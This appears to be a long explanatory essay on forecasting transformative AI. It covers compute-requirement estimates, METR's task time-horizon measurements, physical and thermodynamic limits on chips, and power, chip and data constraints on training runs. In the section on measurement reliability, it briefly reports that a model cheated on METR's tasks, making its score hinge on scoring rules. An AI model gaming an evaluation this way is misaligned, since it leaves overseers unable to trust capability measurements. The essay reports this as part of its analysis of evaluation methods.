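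In 2023 Barnett published a compute-based forecast alongside a distribution for the requirement that peaked near 10³⁵ FLOP. A critic objected that he had used upper-bound assumptions as an overall estimate. The critic argued that imitation was an inefficient way to train and that a requirement of about 10²⁹ FLOP, four OOMs above GPT-4, was more reasonable. Barnett replied that his own distribution was centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. He had lowered the original by a few OOMs because it was an upper bound. He also thought the gap between GPT-4 and 10³² FLOP was smaller than it looked. Counting better algorithms, GPT-4 was about 3 OOMs beyond GPT-3, so 10³² was only about 2.3 more jumps of that size.

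The criticism still identifies a real risk that readers will take the centre of an upper-bound distribution as the most likely requirement and so forecast dates that are too late. The size of that error depends on a downward correction that the scaling law doesn't supply. Barnett's correction of a few orders of magnitude was a judgement, and his critic's was about twice as large.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

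Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, made a different argument in 2021. He asked what developers could have built in 2020 if their computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster. A training run 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) larger than GPT-3's would use about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

He sketched five projects:

- a game-playing system like AlphaStar, hugely enlarged and trained on many games as well as text
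- a giant language model that works in teams of copies of itself
- artificial evolution in simulated worlds
- a rough simulation of a human brain, tuned until it works
- engineering by brute force, with enormous simulations to test designs.

The budget is more than enough for most of these. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the budget covers 300 billion human lifetimes of brain activity. Even if a brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, the level Carlsmith is fairly confident would be enough, it covers 300,000. Cotra's figure for evolution is about 300,000 times the budget, so the evolutionary project would need shortcuts.

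If at least one project would probably have worked, the requirement with 2020 algorithms is probably below 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. The median of Cotra's combined distribution was close to that figure, so a reader who started from her distribution and came to think success was 80% likely would have gained about 0.28 bits of information.

Kokotajlo was more interested in what this implies for smaller increases in computation. It would be strange for someone who puts 80% of their probability within twelve orders of magnitude to put it all near the twelfth. An even spread puts 40% within the first six, which developers could expect to cover much sooner.

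The argument has several weak points. Nobody can run the experiment, and each project is a sketch, so its obstacles might appear only when someone tried to build it. Industry forecasters overlooked such obstacles when they assumed that engineers would find ways to get processors to 10 gigahertz. The hypothetical also multiplies only computation, so developers in 2020 would have had the same text, the same games and the same few ways to score a model's work.

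Having five projects also adds less than it seems to. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 83%. But they could easily all fail for the same reason, such as nobody knowing how to train a system on tasks whose results take months to judge. The combined chance could then be little more than 30%.

The early dates also depend on the assumption that the probability is spread evenly across orders of magnitude. A reader who thinks training must resemble evolution could accept the 80% probability and still put most of it in the last few orders of magnitude.

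Counting better algorithms, Grok 4's training was 5 to 7 OOMs beyond GPT-3's, so developers have since covered about half of the twelve. Transformative AI has not appeared at that scale. For the reader with the even spread, this lowers the chance that the full twelve OOMs are enough from 80% to between 62% and 71%, so the bound still holds but is weaker than it was in 2021.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

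Kokotajlo's bound rests on imagined systems, and the Direct Approach relies on a loss that few people can relate to useful work. METR tests real systems and reports the results in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task about six times, and a program scores the results. For each AI, METR's researchers fit a curve

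ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to match the results. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half, so its base-2 logarithm is *a* ÷ *b*. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes.

A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

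Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 2026 figures below are from METR's data, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
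| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The intervals are wide because the suite had too few long tasks. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now completes tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

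This is faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 Cotra, who by then worked at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. In March she called that forecast much too conservative in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A work week is about 40 hours, so the outcome is near the top of her range, though METR changed its tasks in between.

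### How far the yardstick can be trusted

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although it estimates that time from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

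When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the top of the suite. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, lowering some by as much as 20%. How METR scores cheating can matter far more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if its cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

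A forecaster who extrapolates to months or years also needs the relation between human time and difficulty to hold for tasks that nobody has tested. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the curve's shape from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their curve is nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour are only slightly harder for an AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's chart.

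The tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance for the line to stay straight beyond that. If it flattens again, a small improvement could carry the horizon from a week to several months. If it steepens, the horizon could stall while the models keep improving. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far, which is a separate observation because they fitted their curves without using the models' release dates. But an AI's horizon could leap or stall because of how it is measured, and a forecaster watching only METR's chart could not tell that this was the cause.

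### Choosing the horizon that counts as enough

Time horizons don't directly measure computation, so a forecaster also has to choose the task length that marks the milestone and convert doublings of the horizon into compute.

Forecasters choose different task lengths. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to one month of work, or 167 hours. Sarma and colleagues propose that decision makers revise their longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses forecasting models that turn a chosen horizon into a date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group has called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

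The argument for a short threshold is that companies already divide large projects into pieces that one person can finish in days or weeks, so an AI that handles the pieces might need little more to handle the whole. But METR counts only tasks that nobody can easily split into independent parts, and the hard part of a long project may be fitting the parts together. Reliability is another reason for a longer threshold. An AI that succeeds at each step half the time completes ten steps in a row about once in a thousand attempts, compared with about one in nine if it succeeds 80% of the time. The people METR times also start without knowing the project, like a new hire, so an experienced employee might finish a 40-hour task much sooner.

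Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 OOMs. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to about 0.3 OOMs of effective compute, and if it doubles every seven months, about 0.6. With a starting horizon of 40 hours, the different thresholds give the following results.

| Length that counts as enough | Working hours | Doublings needed | OOMs of effective compute, fast doubling | OOMs of effective compute, slow doubling |
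|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 80 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| One month | 167 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| One year | 2,000 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Ten years | 20,000 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

The conversion assumes that compute and horizons will keep growing together, although developers have also changed how they train models and use more compute for each answer. Even so, doubling the length of the task in the Direct Approach takes about 2 OOMs of compute, three to six times as many as the record of real tasks suggests. The rates need not match, because fooling a judge for twice as many words is different from finishing a job twice as long. But the gap is a reason to think that the Direct Approach's upper bound is loose, as Barnett believed.

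The horizons in the table are anchors because they could be too high or too low. AI that helps to design better AI might transform research before it can complete a month-long task alone. But METR's suite favours work that a program can check, which developers train their models on heavily. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest. By Faisal's account, its designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

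Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR horizons expected for the companies' models, estimated from a broader index of capability, were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If that ratio were constant, a forecaster could correct for it by adding about five doublings, or between 1.6 and 3.2 OOMs of effective compute. But Faisal reports Naam's finding that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If it keeps widening, no fixed correction will work, because the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than the one METR measures.

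## How close are the physical limits of computing?

Physics limits how much computation a kilogram of matter or a joule of energy can deliver. These limits set upper bounds on the supply of computation, and the bounds vary widely. The highest would let a one-kilogram machine repeat all of evolution's computation in under a microsecond. The lowest would let the present kind of chip improve by only about two orders of magnitude.

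### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer with a given amount of energy can run. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ ÷ 2*E* seconds to change into a clearly different state, where *E* is in joules and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E* ÷ πħ operations a second. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 1999) applies this limit to a kilogram of matter that uses its entire mass as energy, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E* = *mc*². The limit is then 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations a second, however many processors share the work.

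Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this machine. Its memory would look like a plasma at about a billion degrees, and correcting its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. A less extreme design, which stores bits on the atomic nuclei in a kilogram of ordinary matter, would reach about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

Both figures are too high to constrain forecasts about this century. Lloyd put the gap between his machine and the computers of the time at forty orders of magnitude, or about 250 years of Moore's law. Markov gave 150 and 600 years for two such calculations. Even the less extreme design is about 25 orders of magnitude beyond an H100. According to Epoch AI, the speed of AI chips doubles every 2.3 years, and at that rate the design is more than 150 years away.

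### Landauer's limit

Energy efficiency gives a tighter limit, because computers erase information all the time. When a chip resets a bit to 0, two possible earlier states, 0 and 1, become one. The laws of physics never merge two states of the world into one, so the difference between them must survive somewhere else, such as in the random motion of nearby molecules. Those molecules then have twice as many possible states as before. Entropy is *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of possible states and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Doubling *W* adds *k* ln 2, and adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature *T* releases

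heat per erased bit ≥ *kT* ln 2

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

To convert erasures into FLOP, a forecaster has to assume how many bits each operation destroys. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers numbers stored in eight bits. An operation takes in two such numbers and returns one, which destroys eight bits, and intermediate steps destroy a few more. At about ten erasures per operation, the limit is roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought put the chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³ at peak performance, which leaves a gap of 6.5 OOMs. Sharma (2026), in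 *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, assumes that chips in real use achieve about 10¹² after accounting for data movement, idle time and cooling, which makes the gap 7.5 OOMs.

Cooling the computer doesn't lower the total minimum energy. The minimum for the computer itself is proportional to temperature, so at 4 kelvin it is 75 times lower than at 300. But an ideal refrigerator that moves heat from 4 kelvin into a 300-kelvin room releases 75 times as much heat as it removes, which exactly cancels the reduction, and real refrigerators release more. According to *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026), a superconducting memory bit can flip using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy, but only at about 4 kelvin, and the refrigeration offsets much of its advantage over ordinary chips.

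That experiment suggests that Landauer's limit is fairly tight for a single bit. It is very loose for whole computers, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the recent pace of improvement. At that pace, chips would need about 45 years to become 6.5 orders of magnitude more efficient.

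### The limit for present-day chips

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), and its limit is much closer. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the least energy that a CMOS chip could use for one operation on 4-bit numbers. The estimate considers three uses of energy.

Transistors use energy when they switch. An energy barrier keeps a transistor in its state, and if the barrier were as low as Landauer's minimum, heat would keep flipping it at random. Reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times that minimum. Allowing for other published estimates, Ho and colleagues assume between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so a multiplication takes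 at least about 30 switches. Control circuits could raise that to 3,000.

Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, in proportion to their length and to the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues assume that the average wire could shrink from about 240 nanometres to between 190 and 12.5, and that the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

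Leakage turns out to be negligible by comparison, as long as voltages don't fall too far.

At the middle of each range, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues repeatedly sampled values at random from all the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because high energy use in one part outweighs low use in the other. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

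The H100, the leading chip when Ho and colleagues wrote, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The work needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of the number of digits, so a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This puts the limit for 16-bit operations at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 2.3 OOMs higher. The table shows how long closing this gap would take if efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite, or grew at Epoch AI's faster rate of 40% a year.

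| Where the limit lies | Multiple of the H100 | Doublings left | Years from 2023, doubling every 2.7 years | Years from 2023, at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation low | 41 | 5.4 | 14 | 11 |
| Central estimate | 207 | 7.7 | 21 | 16 |
| One standard deviation high | 1,040 | 10.0 | 27 | 21 |

On the central estimate, CMOS chips stop getting more efficient between about 2039 and 2044. They could easily stall sooner, because the calculation counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. In the chips of 2023, sending one bit across the chip took about four times as much energy as an entire 16-bit operation, and reading one bit from external memory took more than thirty times as much. The effect already appears in Sharma's figures for Nvidia's latest chips. At 4-bit precision, Rubin (2026) has a lower peak efficiency than Blackwell (2024), about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations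 per joule against 4 × 10¹³, and Nvidia's claimed gains come largely from faster memory and connections. So 4.7 × 10¹⁵ is better as an upper bound than as a prediction of where progress will end. Proposed nearer limits can also be wrong. In 2023, Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* sketched a scenario in which slow memory delayed GPT-5 until 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025.

The CMOS limit allows a chip to match the brain's energy use. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, as in Carlsmith's central estimate, a chip at the 16-bit limit would need between 3 and 4 watts to do the same work.

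### Ways round the CMOS limit

Developers can use less precise numbers. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic saves up to a factor of 16, so a developer who trains at 16 bits today would have 3.5 OOMs of room instead of 2.3 if they could switch entirely to 4 bits. Vendors claim savings of two to four times per halving, so the real gain may be smaller. Developers can also make this gain only once, since a number needs at least one bit.

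Forecasts can go wrong by comparing operations at different numerical precisions. *GATE* caps hardware at 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above its starting value. But the cap is in 4-bit operations and the starting value is in 16-bit ones, so about 1.2 of the five orders of magnitude come from the change of unit.

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can run a calculation forward, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backward to return its memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Such a machine still gives off some heat, but it gives off less the more slowly it runs (Quanta Magazine, *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, 2025). AI work divides easily among processors, so a data centre could use more chips, run each one more slowly, and save energy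 overall.

Reversible computing saves energy by running chips more slowly, so the same work requires buying more chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. In the simplest case, energy per operation falls in proportion to speed, so two chips at half speed would do the work of one on half the electricity. The owner would spend $30,000 more to save $1,500, which makes sense only if chips become much cheaper or power becomes impossible to get. The technology is also at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes a reversible test chip that used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, a saving equal to about one year of the usual improvement.

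The simplest way around a limit on efficiency is to build more chips and use more energy. Physics limits this too, because computers turn the energy they use into heat. *GATE* caps computing at 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off in a year, about 80 times what humanity uses now. At the 4-bit CMOS limit, this gives a ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, with a plausible range of 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹. At the central figure, a training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution, would occupy all the computers on Earth for 500 years. Anyone who expects to need that much with 2020 algorithms is therefore counting on better algorithms to greatly reduce that requirement.

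### Forethought's tally

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, chip efficiency and the number of chips, so the total room for improvement, in orders of magnitude, is the sum of the room for improvement in each. Forethought published a rough tally in March 2025, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

| Source of growth | Room | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
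| Software | about 12 OOMs | The computation in a human lifetime, plus guesses about how far machines could improve on it |
| Chip technology | about 6 OOMs, of which 2 within CMOS | Landauer's limit, with ten erasures per operation |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 OOMs | A hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times today's energy supply |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | about 9 OOMs more | The Sun's total output |

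The total is about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole output of the Sun. The production figure is extreme, because multiplying today's energy supply by 3,000 would mean capturing about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The largest entry, software, is a biological anchor, not a physical limit. Forethought starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in about 30 years. It extrapolates from earlier models to assume that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP. If each FLOP in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, a child would learn with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6, so software could improve by at least 5 OOMs. Forethought adds 4 to 10 OOMs because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. The total is 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12.

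Each step is uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed moves the starting point by two OOMs either way. The 10²⁹ figure was a guess, and xAI used 200 times less compute for Grok 4. Starting from Grok 4, the first step shrinks from 5 OOMs to 2.7 and the midpoint falls to a little under 10 OOMs. The 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain came from interviews in which people guessed how large such gains could be. Tom Davidson, who helped produce that estimate, calls these limits "especially speculative" in the comments on *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and accepts that a much wider range would be fair.

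*GATE* caps the same quantity at only 4 or 5 OOMs, with a range from 1.7 to 8, after considering three rough arguments whose estimates differ widely. One compares a human lifetime with a high estimate of what AGI needs and gives 12 OOMs. Another estimates the smallest network that could classify a standard set of images and gives 10. The third assumes that algorithms will improve by about as much again as they have since 2014, which gives 4. The default is closest to this third estimate, which extrapolates the trend, but no physical law favours it over the others.

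### Dates and takeoff

The limits on chip efficiency hardly matter for most forecasts of when AGI will arrive. At the 10.7-fold rate, effective compute grows by 1.03 OOMs a year, and efficiency gains of 40% a year supply about 0.15 of that. If efficiency stopped improving now and nothing else changed, closing a seven-OOM gap would take 7.9 years instead of 6.8.

The limits do matter to a forecaster who relies on a very loose requirement bound. The table shows how much energy the chips would use at their peak efficiency for three requirements, stated in 2025 algorithms. It assumes 10.7-fold growth from Grok 4, with raw compute contributing a factor of 3.6.

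| Requirement | Year reached | FLOP actually performed | Energy with H100s | Energy at the central CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2028 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 6 TWh | 0.03 TWh |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 2032 | 4.4 × 10³⁰ | 900 TWh | 4 TWh |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2039 | 2.7 × 10³⁴ | 5 million TWh | 26,000 TWh |

For comparison, the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, and humanity used about 170,000 TWh of energy in total. A requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP is feasible even without better chips. At 10³⁴, nine years of 40% gains would cut the energy to about 40 TWh, a heavy but conceivable load. At 10⁴¹, even perfect CMOS chips would use about 15% of humanity's current energy supply on a single training run. The 2039 date is therefore not credible as a latest date for AGI unless algorithms improve much faster or a technology beyond CMOS arrives in time. Whether anyone could supply power and chips for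 the smaller runs depends more on grids and factories than on physics.

Physical limits and Forethought's software estimate matter more for what happens after AI can do AI research. If AI systems then speed up their own development, which forecasters call a takeoff or an intelligence explosion, the remaining room for improvement determines how far this can go. Suppose algorithms now improve threefold a year (0.48 OOMs) and AI systems doing the research make this ten times faster. Then 4 OOMs of software improvement would take ten months, and 12 would take two and a half years. Four OOMs is less than the total gain in effective compute between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and 12 is about twice that gain.

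Chip limits would hardly matter in a takeoff that fast. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories that took roughly two years each to build, so AI-designed chips could add little computing capacity in the first ten months. Landauer's limit and the supply of sunlight would constrain only a takeoff that lasted long enough to rebuild the chip industry, possibly with technology other than CMOS.

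## Can money, power, chips, data or latency stop the growth of training runs?

Training runs could stop growing long before chips reach a physical limit if developers run short of money, electricity, chips or text. The date for one predicted ceiling has almost passed, so we can compare it with actual training runs. Others apply to 2030. Evidence from 2026 suggests that power and chips will slow the growth of training runs around the end of the decade, while data, latency and money leave more room for growth.

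### A ceiling whose date has passed

In 2018 OpenAI researchers found that the compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. In *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated how long anyone could afford to continue this trend. At Google's cloud prices, a training run on the trend would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory, by October 2022, and more than the annual GDP of the United States by June 2026.

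Falling compute prices hardly change the date when the cost of training would pass US GDP, because growth of 11.5-fold a year cancels out a tenfold price cut in less than a year. The date would be November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

Lohn and Musser reached a similar date by looking at chip supply. They assumed that about 35 million AI chips reach data centres each year, and found that by December 2025 training a single model would take every chip in every data centre for three years. Their supply figure was about ten times too high. Nvidia, which they estimated had 80% of the market, reportedly shipped 2.6 million data-centre chips in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Correcting the error brings the date forward by only about a year.

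The trend broke, as Lohn and Musser said it would have to. At the old pace, the largest run at the end of 2025 would have used about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 3,000 times as much as Grok 4. Training compute instead grew an average of about 4.4-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on larger runs, and they advised governments to invest in researchers before computing power. Developers have since trained models with 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3, and Epoch AI attributes a significant part of the improvement in AI to such growth. Algorithms also improved quickly, but they did not replace growth in compute.

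The GDP calculation could not support that conclusion. It ruled out a continuation of the old trend, 11.5-fold growth a year, through 2026. It left open every slower rate, including rates fast enough to transform the field, so it did not show whether compute would keep driving progress. In the same brief, Lohn and Musser calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion. On their assumptions that is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to what xAI used for Grok 4. They considered the price well within a national budget and worried more about communication bottlenecks between thousands of chips, which engineers managed to relieve.

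### Power

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether slower growth in training compute, about fourfold a year, could last until 2030. Six years of growth at that rate would raise the compute for a training run from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times what GPT-4 used. Epoch AI estimated the supply of power, chips and data in 2030, and how large a run one developer could make with its share. It also estimated the limit set by latency, the delay in passing results between chips.

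Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. The chips, cooling and other equipment needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times 27 megawatts, or some 6 gigawatts (GW).

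US data centres could draw about 40 GW in 2024. At 15% growth a year they would reach 90 GW in 2030, of which other uses might take 60 GW. If the largest company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to one run, it would have 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty in each step, the range is 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP if the developer spreads the run over many sites. A single campus of 1 to 5 GW would allow 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

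Total growth in electricity use has matched these assumptions well. Earlier in 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres worldwide would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency's November outlook raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000. Both projections imply growth of about 15% a year.

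The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year, whereas Epoch AI put the growth of AI's power capacity in North America at 47% a year. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, three times the electricity supports about 16 times the computation, or 1.7-fold growth a year. The world's AI computing power has recently grown 2.3-fold a year. Either the IEA's projection is too low or growth in computing power will slow markedly.

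Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports from the November outlook that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 GW. If Epoch AI's shares hold, one developer could use about 13 GW of that for a single run, or 6.5 GW if only half the capacity is built by 2030. Even the lower figure exceeds the 6 GW that was enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the 2024 calculation.

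But that calculation assumed that runs would last three times as long. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, cites reports that leading runs have settled at about two months. Without the tripling, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 17 GW. The report accordingly projects about 10 GW for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. At that ratio, the 93 sites would support a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP if companies built them all, and about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP if they built half.

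Money can buy more power, but only slowly. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building gas plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of the chips if the run used H100s, or 40% if it used the chips of 2030, and that the plants would take under two years to build. Since then, orders for gas turbines have risen by 70% in one year, and *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's work, puts the wait for a turbine at five years. A turbine ordered today would arrive near the end of 2031. Developers have proposed 70 GW of power plants on data-centre sites but have only 5.6 GW under construction. The top of Epoch AI's range, 45 GW for one developer, now looks out of reach by 2030.

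### Chips and memory

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100% annually. The limits on production were advanced packaging, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins processors and memory into a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. On the central projection, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range is 20 million to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If TSMC used all its most advanced production lines for AI chips, these limits would rise about tenfold.

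The IEA describes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that developed over six months, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Yet sales of AI computing power have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. That is within the range of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold implied by Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions of 30% to 100% more chips and 44% more speed per chip each year.

Chip supply would still slow the largest runs even if no component ran short. *AI in 2030* estimates that total AI computing power grows 2.3-fold a year and the largest runs grow four- to fivefold, so the share of the world's AI chips used by a leading run, about 2.5% in 2025, roughly doubles every year. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that one run could get at most about 26% of the stock, with a range of 16% to 40%. At recent growth rates, a run would reach 26% in 2028 or 2029. After that, the largest runs could grow only as fast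 as the stock of chips, at about half the recent rate, unless a government or a merger concentrated the chips further.

### Data

The data ceiling follows from the rule that training FLOP is about 6 × parameters × tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla work suggests about 20 training tokens for each parameter, which gives

training FLOP ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, over 30 times the largest known training dataset in 2024. By the formula, that supports a run of nearly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The internet also holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens of text, they add about 400 trillion tokens, but the figure could be between 2 and 290 tokens. Developers also discard poor data and can use good data more than once.

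Epoch AI estimated a total of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Compute grows with the square of the data, so a fifty-fold uncertainty about tokens becomes a more than thousandfold uncertainty about compute.

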